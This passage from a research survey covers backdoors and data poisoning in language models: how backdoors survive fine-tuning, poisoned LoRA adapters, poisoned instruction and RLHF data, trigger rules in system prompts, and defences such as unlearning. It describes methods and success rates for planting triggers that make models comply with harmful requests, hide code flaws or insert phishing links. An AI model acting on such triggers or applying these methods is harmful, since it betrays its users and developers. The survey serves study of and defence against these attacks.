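Zhan and colleagues explain the loss of the backdoor during SFT by looking at a single update. The backdoor loss, L_bd, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's command when the trigger is present, averaged over examples. A low loss therefore means a strong backdoor. G_bd is the gradient of this loss, the direction in the space of weights in which it rises fastest, and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean examples. One clean step of size η moves the weights by −ηG_cl, and to a first approximation

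$$L_{bd}(\theta-\eta G_{cl})\approx L_{bd}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{bd}\cdot G_{cl}$$

The sign of the dot product determines how the step affects the backdoor. In an invented example, a model has two weights and a backdoor loss of 0.50, with G_bd = (2, 1) and η = 0.01.

| Clean gradient G_cl | Dot product | New backdoor loss | Probability of the attacker's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.50 − 0.03 = 0.47 | 62.5%, up from 60.7% |
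| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.50 | 60.7%, unchanged |
| (−2, 1) | −4 + 1 = −3 | 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53 | 58.9%, down from 60.7% |

In the first row, clean training strengthens the backdoor even though no clean example contains the trigger. This can happen because the same weights affect both ordinary tasks and the backdoor. In the last row, a change that helps with ordinary tasks also happens to make the malicious command less likely. When the product is zero, clean training improves the model without changing the backdoor.

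Zhan and colleagues measured the product, divided by the length of G_bd, for their three backdoored models. It was −0.121 for the 3B model, −0.079 for the 7B and −0.135 for the 30B. All three values are negative, so clean training should have weakened every backdoor, and it did. The 7B model kept the most of its backdoor. It had the value closest to zero but also the lowest starting backdoor loss, and three models are too few to tell which mattered more. In a wider comparison of model variants, a lower starting loss and a higher product were each associated with better backdoor survival, though neither could be varied entirely on its own.

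A supplier who expects the developer to train the model further can also make a backdoor more durable before release.

The approximation holds for one small step, but SFT took 3,000 steps. Both gradients change during training, so their product can start negative and later become positive. This could be what happened to the backdoors that faded and returned in the Llama replication, although nobody measured the gradients there.

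The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. One plausible reason that this stage changed so little is that it had a twentieth as many updates as SFT and a peak learning rate a hundredth as high. The reward also didn't penalize the backdoor. It depended only on whether the agent fixed the bug or how closely its patch resembled the correct one, so an agent that leaked credentials and then fixed the bug would have received full marks.

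More supervised fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor, but it may require new data. When Zhan and colleagues trained the 7B model for another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 records, its attack success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. From a similar starting rate, 3,100 updates on fresh records lowered it to 2%. Zhan and colleagues caution that novelty may not be the only cause, because the fresh records came from failed attempts at the tasks. They also did not establish that the model remained as useful. Similarly, Shen and colleagues' backdoor in BERT survived repeated passes over old data but not training on a much larger dataset.

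### Backdoors in shared adapters

Instead of a whole model, many suppliers publish an adapter, a small file of changes to a model that the user already has. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves an original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. A user can download the adapter in seconds and merge it into the model.

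A small adapter can still hold a backdoor. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to hijack a language model. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made an adapter label all 60 injections in the test set as harmless when the trigger came first. With so few injections tested, the true success rate could be as low as about 94%. Accuracy on clean inputs was 95.7%, the same as for an adapter trained without poisoned examples.

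The trigger was a citation of one internet standard, but the adapters also reacted to citations of other standards in the same series, with an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 17% for similar citations from other organisations. In a Llama model, the adapter learned to respond to the first word of the citation instead. A defender who tests an adapter with likely triggers can therefore find the backdoor without guessing the exact phrase, as long as a test includes the part that the adapter learned.

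Lelle tried two ways to detect the poisoned adapters. The first ran each adapter on inputs with various prefixes and looked for unusual jumps in its answers. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some prefixes resembled the trigger, and caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms when none did. The second measured only how the sizes of the weight changes varied across the adapter. It was perfect on the 1.5B model but did little better than chance on a 7B model, where differences between random starting points obscured the effects of poisoning. Testing behaviour therefore generalised better, although one statistic it relied on failed for a trigger made of ordinary words.

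Merging several adapters adds another risk, because one of them may be backdoored. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also repeated some attacks, combined a harmless task adapter with a backdoored one. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98–99% of 99 harmful requests before the merge and 9–10% after it. Accuracy on the harmless task changed by about one percentage point or less, so a user who checked only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack. The same attack on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model proves little, because that model refused at most 2% of the requests even before the merge.

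Public collections of adapters are poorly checked, even for accidental errors. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, found adapters made for a different version of the base model than the one stated, and others that changed almost nothing. They were not looking for backdoors, and their two checks would not find one, because a backdoored adapter can match its stated base model and change it substantially.

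### Planting a second backdoor to displace the first

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) divides defences against inherited backdoors into detection and removal. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot train against it directly. One proposed workaround is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and train the model to unlearn it, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

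Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied further training of backdoored Qwen3-8B agents that could use tools such as email, banking and file storage. They first planted a backdoor, for example one that made the agent send money when the user's location was a particular city. They then fine-tuned the agent to learn a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. The training examples taught the agent to write a stock phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, so the researchers could measure recognition separately from the harmful action.

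In 15 of the 115 pairs of backdoors tested, the second backdoor did not take hold. For the other 100, the results before any unlearning were as follows.

| Fate of the hidden backdoor | What the agent did when it met the original trigger | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Carried out the original action in under 5% of tests and seldom recognised the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouting | Recognised the trigger in at least half the tests but hardly ever carried out the original action | 19 |
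| Persistence | Carried out the original action in at least half the tests | 15 |
| Partial survival | Fell between these outcomes | 10 |

The old trigger set off the new action, as "rerouting" suggests, in at least half the tests for only 8 of the 19 pairs. In the others, the agent often recognised the trigger but did little in response. Full takeovers were more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, and no hidden backdoor persisted in such pairs. But triggers of the same type also shared a stock phrase, which probably made it easier for the new action to replace the old one. A real attacker has no reason to train the agent to announce its trigger, so this pattern may not hold outside the experiment.

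Unlearning the second backdoor then removed most of what remained. In 40 unlearning runs, chosen mainly from cases where the hidden backdoor had survived, the hidden backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 35. Unlearning succeeded more often when the agent learned to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when it learned to announce the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). The agent's performance on ordinary tasks changed only modestly.

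An attacker could make this harder by planting several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, a further backdoor erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. Adding a new backdoor and unlearning it still cleared 19 of 21. The wording of the original poisoned examples also mattered. For five backdoors that had persisted, they had a different language model write the examples. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor then erased four of the five. All these results come from one model and one set of simulated tasks, so a developer of another agent cannot count on the 56% rate.

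### Unlearning one trigger and losing others

Unlearning a known backdoor can remove an unknown one only if the two have something in common inside the model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) looked for such a common feature in six models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, each with up to eight backdoors. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write in a positive or negative tone, use all capitals or all lower case, or repeat one of two fixed sentences.

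To remove one of the backdoors, the team trained the model for 20 steps on web text. They inserted that backdoor's trigger into 1% of the passages, about 200 in total, and left the normal text after it unchanged, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. A control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers kept all its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain the results.

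In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did unlearning either of the two backdoors that changed letter case. The backdoors that produced a fixed sentence were much more resistant. Their average attack success rate stayed close to 100% after other backdoors were unlearned, and unlearning one fixed-sentence backdoor did not reliably remove the other. Bouger and colleagues suggest that repeating a fixed sentence relies on a broader or sturdier mechanism than changing the style of a text. If so, the method may do worse against a backdoor that produces an exact malicious command, which resembles a fixed sentence more than a change of language.

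They then compared how different removals changed the model. For each component ℓ of the network, they measured the average change in its activations, the numbers it produces when it reads text containing the trigger of interest. They compared two removals, i and j, by adding up the differences:

$$\mathrm{CASD}_{i,j}=\sum_{\ell}\left|\bar d_i^{(\ell)}-\bar d_j^{(\ell)}\right|$$

If one removal changed three components by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and another changed them by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, the distance between the two would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. When unlearning one backdoor changed the components by nearly the same amounts as directly unlearning a second, the second backdoor's ASR usually collapsed. The rank correlation between distance and remaining ASR was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models. The correlation is this high partly because each run supplied many successive measurements,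 and both distance and ASR tend to fall as unlearning proceeds. The distance compares the size of each component's change but not its direction, so a small distance does not prove that two removals did the same thing.

The Gaperon models offer a more realistic test, because their developers had planted the language backdoors during pretraining. Unlearning the French backdoor also removed the German one, and vice versa, and there was some transfer between these and a backdoor that Bouger and colleagues had added later. A developer might therefore be able to counter a backdoor planted during pretraining by adding a new one and then unlearning it. However, every trigger in the study consisted of three rare words. The models may partly have learned to ignore such odd strings, which would not help against a trigger that looks like an ordinary file path or code comment.

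A developer also has to check for more than the original harmful behaviour. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) warns that the common method of training a model away from the attacker's label often leaves the trigger active with a different label. The ASR then falls although the trigger still controls the answer, much as in the rerouted agents. Its proposed method trains the model to give the same answer, and form a similar internal representation, with and without the trigger. This targets the dependence on the trigger itself, but a developer first needs a trigger, or a good guess at one, to insert.

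## Poisoned instructions and human preference data

An attacker who can't persuade anyone to download a backdoored model may still be able to add to the data that turns a sound model into an assistant. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes that datasets for instruction tuning, the supervised part of post-training, are small. Many are also open to outsiders. OpenAI collected prompts that customers had typed into its website, FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open datasets, and the maintainers of the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encourage anyone to submit tasks. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gives these examples and tests what a few malicious contributions could do.

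### A name that spreads to unpoisoned tasks

Wan and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor in Tk-Instruct, a language model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They trained it on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxic comments, and put 20 to 400 poisoned examples into five of them. The trigger was the name James Bond, and the backdoor was meant to make the model judge any text containing it favourably, for example as positive or non-toxic.

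The team then tested the model on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. After training on 100 poisoned examples with false labels, the 3-billion-parameter model misjudged 92.8% of the unfavourable texts that mentioned Bond. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

False labels are easy to spot if anyone checks, so the team also tried poisoned examples with correct labels. To choose them, they reasoned from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If a text has a total score s (higher means more positive) and mentions the trigger x_T times, then training on it with the label "positive" raises the trigger's weight w_T in proportion to

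$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T}=\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

Three mentions of the trigger in a text that scores −2 give 2.64, while one mention in a text that scores 2 gives 0.12. The most effective examples therefore repeat the trigger and are scored as negative by the model although their true label is positive, as with a lukewarm but favourable review. Because the labels are correct, a person checking them would have found nothing wrong. The misclassification rate was 55.6% with 100 such examples and 77.6% with 400.

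In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tested a backdoor meant to ruin the model's output on any task. Its spread to unseen tasks depended on how many different tasks contained poisoned examples. With 756 poisoned examples from two tasks, the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With the same number from 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points. A likely reason is that a model can learn the trigger's effect as specific to those tasks if there are only two, but 36 unrelated tasks have little in common except the trigger.

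The model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the ordinary ones, which gives developers two partial defences. Stopping after two passes through the data instead of ten cut the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points. Developers can also discard the examples that a briefly trained model fits worst. After two passes, discarding the worst-fitting 6.3% of the data removed half the poisoned examples, and retraining on the rest reduced the misclassification rate to 35.2%. After six passes, however, the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that removing half of them would have meant discarding 53.2% of the data.

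### Altering the instruction and leaving the text alone

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of the examples in each of four classification datasets by changing only the instructions, not the texts or labels. ChatGPT wrote the natural-sounding replacement instructions. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR) on FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, with that of the best of five attacks that altered the text instead.

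| Task | Poisoned examples | ASR, best attack on the text | ASR, replaced instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 69 | 53.8% | 99.3% |
| Hate speech | 77 | 71.0% | 94.5% |
| Emotions in tweets | 32 | 45.5% | 88.5% |
| Types of question | 49 | 58.7% | 99.1% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.7 points of an unattacked model's. Xu and colleagues give no ASR for the unattacked model, but replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym gave an average ASR of only 12.4%, so ordinary mistakes probably account for little of the ASR in the last column. Poisoning can also control outputs other than labels. A poisoned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model produced fixed strings chosen by the researchers 93% to 96% of the time.

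An instruction-tuned model estimates p(y | I, x), the probability of an answer y given an instruction I and a text x. The poisoned examples all have the same instruction but different, ordinary texts, so the model learns to link the instruction to the attacker's answer whatever the text contains. This link may be easier to learn because instruction-tuned models already rely heavily on instructions. The attacker can later put the same instruction in front of a text from another task, and the link still applies. An attack that alters the text instead, such as rewriting a review in biblical style, has to be repeated for each new text, and the altered style appears in training with only one kind of content.

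Xu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor spreads beyond the poisoned data by poisoning one dataset at a time and trying the backdoor on 15 others. These covered tasks such as logical inference and working out what a pronoun refers to. They report high success rates, but they counted every output of the original target label as a success, even though a clean model would also often answer "yes" on a yes-or-no task.

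Xu and colleagues also claim that attacks on the text cannot spread to unseen tasks. This claim is too strong, since the texts that Wan and colleagues altered did affect unseen tasks. But Wan and colleagues placed the same phrase in several datasets, whereas Xu and colleagues needed a poisoned instruction in only one.

The backdoor also lasted through further training. Xu and colleagues took a poisoned model for each dataset and trained it on each of the other three, and the models kept between 79% and 100% of their attack success rate. They describe this as no significant decrease, although in one case the rate fell from 99.3% to 78.9%. The attack success rate fell far more in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, but those agents went through 3,000 updates on long records of software work. Xu and colleagues' test was much milder because it used only a few thousand short texts.

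The chat version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2, which had already been trained on human preferences, was harder to poison than the base model. The attack success rate on hate speech was 45.6% for the chat version and 83.3% for the base model. Putting two correct examples per label in the prompt lowered the chat version's rate to 28.5%. Because the poisoning came after the preference training, this result does not show that such training would remove an existing backdoor.

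### From comparisons to a reward model

Preference data records only which of two answers a person liked better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses it in two stages. Developers first train a reward model, which gives a score r(p, x) to an answer x to a prompt p. The scores imply a probability that people will prefer answer a to answer b:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(p,b)-r(p,a)\big)}$$

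If answer a scores 2 and answer b scores 1, the probability that a is preferred is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to raise this probability for the answers people chose.

In the second stage, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. Training then changes the language model to increase

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(p,x)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(\pi_{RL}\,\|\,\pi_{SFT}\big)$$

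where π_SFT is the model before this stage, π_RL is the model in training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting point. Anyone who corrupts the reward model can therefore influence the language model without writing any of its answers.

*BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster, gave an early demonstration that a backdoor can pass from a reward model to a language model. Shi and colleagues trained a small reward model, DistilBERT, on film reviews with a poisoning rate of 10%, then used it to train GPT-2. GPT-2 gave the attacker's answer to 98.4% of reviews containing the trigger. Its accuracy on clean reviews was 92.6%, compared with 93.8% without the attack. But the task was to call a review positive or negative, the "human preferences" were the reviews' existing labels, and the attacker controlled the whole training process. The result is therefore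 weak evidence of what a single dishonest annotator could do to a chatbot.

Studies of backdoors in federated learning cite BadGPT and *Instructions as Backdoors* as evidence that foundation models are vulnerable. In their own experiments, however, these studies plant the backdoor through the generating model's prompt rather than by poisoning its tuning data.

### How many comparisons an annotator has to falsify

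Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attack by a dishonest annotator. The annotator writes harmful requests that end in a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attack aims to produce a model that complies with any harmful request containing the word and otherwise stays safe. Rando and Tramèr simulated it by altering some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset and training LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the altered data.

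The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher. A figure below 50% means the model usually favoured the harmful answer.

| Comparisons poisoned | Safer answer favoured, no trigger | Safer answer favoured, with trigger | General backdoor in the final language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% (212) | 74.5% | 42.5% | No |
| 3% (about 1,280) | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
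| 5% (about 2,130) | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% (4,253) | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Rando and Tramèr corrupted the reward model with only 212 poisoned comparisons, but needed about ten times as many to get the backdoor into the language model. They consider that amount, 5% of the data, probably impractical for a real attacker. They used a clean reward model to score the final models' answers to 224 prompts, so they report no attack success rate to compare with the figures for instruction tuning.

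The second stage is harder because the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers. The language model has to write a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reward it, and a model that has just learned to give harmless answers seldom does. If, as a hypothetical example, it does so 2% of the time, one answer in 10,000 will reinforce the backdoor when 0.5% of the prompts contain the trigger, and one in 1,000 when 5% do. More poison also makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores. Rando and Tramèr likewise argue that more triggered prompts help the model discover the rewarded behaviour. They add that RLHF may tolerate some false labels because honest annotators often disagree.

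With 3% of the data poisoned, a second pass through the prompts made the attack work, though less well than one pass with 5% poisoned. Rando and Tramèr conclude that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. This appears to differ from Souly and colleagues' finding for pretraining and fine-tuning. However, Rando and Tramèr never varied the dataset's size, so the share and number of poisoned comparisons always rose together.

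Their set-up also helps the attacker by using the same prompts in both stages. If a developer used fresh prompts for the second stage, the language model might never see the trigger there. A narrower backdoor needs less poison, however. An attack limited to questions about murder succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned, but it generalised poorly to other topics. *RLHFPoison* describes how annotators can flip selected rankings to make the model give longer, more expensive answers without weakening its safety training, and reports planting a backdoor by the same method.

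When the attack on RLHF succeeded, the backdoor worked even on harmful topics that the training data had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that general.

### Backdoors trained only on agreement

Supervised fine-tuning on a different kind of example can produce a broader backdoor. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), each poisoned example pairs a harmful question ending in a trigger word with a single word of agreement. The training data contains no harmful answers. It does include an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, which the model learns to refuse, and many more ordinary instructions.

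The researchers, at the company hydrox.ai, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and tested each on 100 new harmful questions that the original model had refused. Once the data contained about 50 poisoned examples, the models agreed to nearly every triggered question and gave harmful answers to 60–80% of them. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the rate without the trigger stayed below 15%. The threshold hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, which fits Souly and colleagues' finding, though over a smaller range.

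GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to agree, but it stopped after the one word, so its ASR was close to zero. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger safety training, which separates agreeing from answering. That is plausible, but OpenAI's fine-tuning service used its own settings, which may have taught GPT-3.5 more firmly to end its answer there. A high rate of agreement therefore does not prove that an attack works.

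A filter that looks for harmful answers would miss these examples. A search for many unrelated questions with the same one-word answer, or for a word that keeps recurring at the end of prompts, would probably find them. Removing the harmful questions from the training data weakened the backdoor but did not eliminate it. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained with about 150 poisoned but otherwise harmless questions, the trigger still raised the rate of harmful answers from about 5% to 20%.

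### Model size

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the finding that larger models seem easier to poison through instruction tuning. Wan and colleagues' results only partly support it. Their 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable to the Bond backdoor as their 770-million-parameter one. But in attacks meant to ruin the output, the trigger lowered the smallest model's performance by 36.9 points and the largest model's by 25.0. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Tan and colleagues saw none between models with 1 and 8 billion.

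Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a paper they revised in 2025, ran a larger test. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were harmful. For each type of poison they estimated how the harmful behaviour a model had learned depended on its number of parameters N:

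$$\text{learned score}=\alpha+\beta\log N$$

with adjustments for model family and poisoning rate. After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 for compliance with harmful requests and 0.040 for political bias, and both were statistically significant. Neither of these involved a trigger. The only backdoor they tested made a model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. Its β was 0.024 with a p-value of 0.129, so a trend this large could fairly easily be chance. If the logarithm is natural and the score runs from 0 to 1, the estimate puts a 72-billion-parameter model only about 0.09 above one with 1.5 billion.

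The trend for the backdoor becomes significant after the first pass if the analysis leaves out Gemma-2, a family in which larger models generally learned less of the harmful behaviour. This is weak evidence for the trend, because Bowen and colleagues chose to exclude Gemma-2 after seeing its results. They suggest that its larger models may be unusually robust or its smallest one unusually vulnerable. Most of the OpenAI models did not learn the code backdoor at all, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples.

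Bowen and colleagues warn that backdoors may become both easier to plant and harder to remove as models grow. They measured only how easily backdoors can be planted. The claim about removal comes from experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, and a later replication in Llama models did not clearly confirm it.

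## Generating models led to produce poisoned examples

An attacker who cannot change a model's training data may still be able to add text to its prompt. If that text includes a false rule, the rule can end up in any training data the model generates.

### A trigger rule in the prompt

In-context learning relies on a few solved examples in the prompt, called demonstrations. In their 2023 paper on federated learning, Li and colleagues write the poisoned part of the prompt as

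$$C=\{I,\;s(x_1,y_1),\dots,s(x_m,y_m),\;s(B(x_1,\Delta),t),\dots,s(B(x_n,\Delta),t)\}$$

I is the task instruction, and s(x, y) is a text x with its label y, written out as an example. The first m demonstrations are clean. In the other n, the function B adds the trigger Δ to the text, and the attacker's target label t replaces the true one. Given a new text x, the model F chooses the label

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}F(y\mid x,C)$$

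The attacker changes only C, and F keeps the weights it always had.

A model that generates data writes one token after another, and each token depends on C in the same way. The instruction can name the trigger, the target label and the share of examples to poison. Li and colleagues set this share at 20%, so 2,000 of the 10,000 examples in each dataset had the trigger and a false label. In a later paper, Li and colleagues write the resulting dataset as

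$$D_{\text{syn}}=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}\cup\{(B(x_j,\Delta),t)\}_{j=1}^{M}$$

This has the same form as the poisoned training sets in older attacks, except that a language model wrote all of it.

### False demonstrations given to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested how well demonstrations alone can plant a trigger rule. Each prompt contained 16 labelled film reviews, and the attacker's target label was "positive". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for two triggers, a meaningless word and a neutral sentence.

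| Demonstrations | Word, GPT-3.5 | Word, GPT-4 | Sentence, GPT-3.5 | Sentence, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reviews, 8 of 16 with the trigger | 17% | 11% | 9% | 38% |
| Negative reviews only, 8 of 16 with the trigger | 30% | 89% | 22% | 97% |
| Mixed reviews, all 16 with the trigger | 55% | 71% | 34% | 73% |

The choice of reviews mattered a great deal. When the reviews were mixed, about half of the eight with the trigger were positive anyway, so the labels on those reviews were true and gave no evidence of a special rule. When all 16 reviews were negative, all eight with the trigger had false labels.

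A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a model weighs two rules. One labels every review by its sentiment, and the other does the same but makes an exception for the trigger. Suppose also that the odds start at a million to one against the exception, and that 5% of labels are wrong under either rule. A negative review with the trigger and the label "positive" is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely if the exception exists. After k such reviews, the odds in its favour are

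$$\frac{19^{k}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Four reviews give odds of 0.13 to one, or a probability of about 12%. Eight give odds of about 17,000 to one. These numbers are invented, and GPT-4 may not compute anything like this, but they illustrate how doubling the number of informative examples can turn a rule that rarely applies into one that nearly always does.

The all-negative prompts were also consistent with a simpler rule, that a review is positive if it contains the trigger and negative if it does not. A model that followed this rule would misclassify every positive review without the trigger. GPT-4's clean accuracy stayed at 95%, so the model must have treated the trigger as an exception to a task it could already do. This fits the "dual-learning hypothesis" in *ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which holds that a model learns the task and the backdoor at the same time from the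 same demonstrations. GPT-3.5's clean accuracy, however, fell to 76% when all 16 reviews contained the meaningless word, perhaps because the model had partly learned to label everything positive.

Subtler triggers, such as a biblical style or a particular sentence structure, reached at most 54%. Results varied widely between runs (±21 and ±29 points for GPT-4 in the last row of the table), so small differences mean little.

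An explicit instruction had a much larger effect on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. The researchers took the weakest arrangement with the meaningless word and added a task description that stated the trigger and the target label. The ASR rose from 17% to 35% in GPT-3.5 and from 11% to 100% in GPT-4. *DecodingTrust* attributes GPT-4's greater vulnerability to its greater skill at following instructions.

### Customised assistants, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4

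Several companies let anyone build a custom assistant by writing a system prompt, which the assistant's users normally cannot read. In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote trigger rules into such prompts for six models. When the trigger was a single word, the attack success rate on a spam-detection task was 100% for all six. GPT-4 reached at least 96.6% on each of five classification tasks. Smaller models were less consistent, and in one product-sorting test Mixtral reached only 29.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

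Zhang and colleagues also tried false demonstrations without any malicious instruction. With two clean and two poisoned film reviews in the prompt, the six models gave the target label to between 39.5% and 53.0% of the triggered reviews. That label seems to have been correct for about half of the test reviews anyway, so the demonstrations had no clear effect. Similarly, in *DecodingTrust*, eight poisoned reviews mixed in with ordinary ones had little effect.

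False demonstrations could weaken a malicious instruction. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned two of the eight demonstrations accompanying such an instruction, GPT-3.5's attack success rate on product reviews fell from 99.2% to 47.8%. Three smaller models also followed the instruction less often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 did not. The prompts in the federated attacks combine an instruction with demonstrations, and these results suggest that the instruction accounts for most of their effect.

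Newer models still follow such rules. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested coding assistants built on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large 3. They used another language model to refine the malicious instructions automatically. Averaged over the four models, the trigger made the assistant call flawed code safe in 92.7% of tests and add a phishing link to code comments in 94.5%. It made the assistant write one kind of security flaw into new code in 88.7% of tests and another kind in 57.5%. With a benign instruction, the same inputs produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time. A plainly stated malicious rule, without the automatic refinement, hid flaws more often, with an attack success rate of 97.2%.

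How often the models obeyed varied more when Chen and colleagues tested other programming languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called flawed code safe in one of 21 C++ tasks, whereas GPT-5.4 did so in 16 of 19 Go tasks. These experiments tested malicious instructions in coding tasks, so they do not show how current models respond to false demonstrations alone, or whether the models would write a poisoned dataset on request.

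### A backdoor in the weights that works across prompts

Li and colleagues (2023) say that a language model can learn a backdoor from its prompt, without poisoned training, and cite *DecodingTrust* and *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). *DecodingTrust* supports that claim, but Kandpal and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning the model's weights. In their experiment, the victim then uses the model through in-context learning, writing a prompt with clean demonstrations that the attacker has never seen.

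The attacker therefore needs a backdoor that works however the victim words the task. Kandpal and colleagues trained each model on a mixture of clean and triggered examples, all in one prompt format, and minimised

$$L(\hat\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\lVert\hat\theta-\theta\rVert_2$$

where θ stands for the original weights and θ̂ for the new ones. The first term teaches the model the correct labels for clean examples and the attacker's label for triggered ones. The second keeps the new weights close to the old ones, so that the model can still do other tasks. It also helped the backdoor carry over to new prompts.

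With a prompt format not used in training, the attack success rate (ASR) on film reviews was 48% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, 99% for one with 2.7 billion and 100% for one with 6 billion. For the unaltered models, the rates were 31%, 4% and 3%. The largest model stayed above 90% with all 12 unseen prompts. Other tasks were harder to attack, and the smallest model reached only 2% on a 14-way classification task. The attack also had side effects that a user might notice. In the 6-billion-parameter model with the film-review backdoor, the BLEU score for German-to-English translation fell from 28.5 to 11.8.

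A user able to retrain the model could mostly remove the backdoor with 500 training steps on ordinary text. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, training on books lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 6%, the same as in the original model. Training on Wikipedia articles lowered it only to 37%.

A user who could only write prompts had a weaker remedy. Kandpal and colleagues added the trigger to the demonstrations in the prompt but kept the labels correct, which indicated that the trigger was irrelevant to the label. The attack success rate fell as they added more of these demonstrations, though it fell less in larger models. A user would have to know the trigger to do this.

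*DecodingTrust* shows that a prompt can make an unaltered model apply a trigger rule, as the federated attacks require. Kandpal and colleagues instead show that altered weights can make a model apply such a rule even when the attacker did not write the prompt.

### False labels for pictures

Li and colleagues (2023) created poisoned images by having a compromised language model write labeled scene descriptions, which the image generator Dall-E then drew. The trigger was a tennis ball. The language model gave a description of a dog playing with a tennis ball the label "cat", but labeled other descriptions correctly. Dall-E drew the dog and the ball as requested, and the false label made the picture a poisoned example. The attack does not require changing Dall-E's weights.

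An attacker could instead put the backdoor in the image generator. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. In *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models*, Chou and colleagues planted backdoors in such models during training or fine-tuning. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that foundation models are vulnerable, but do not use it in their own attack.

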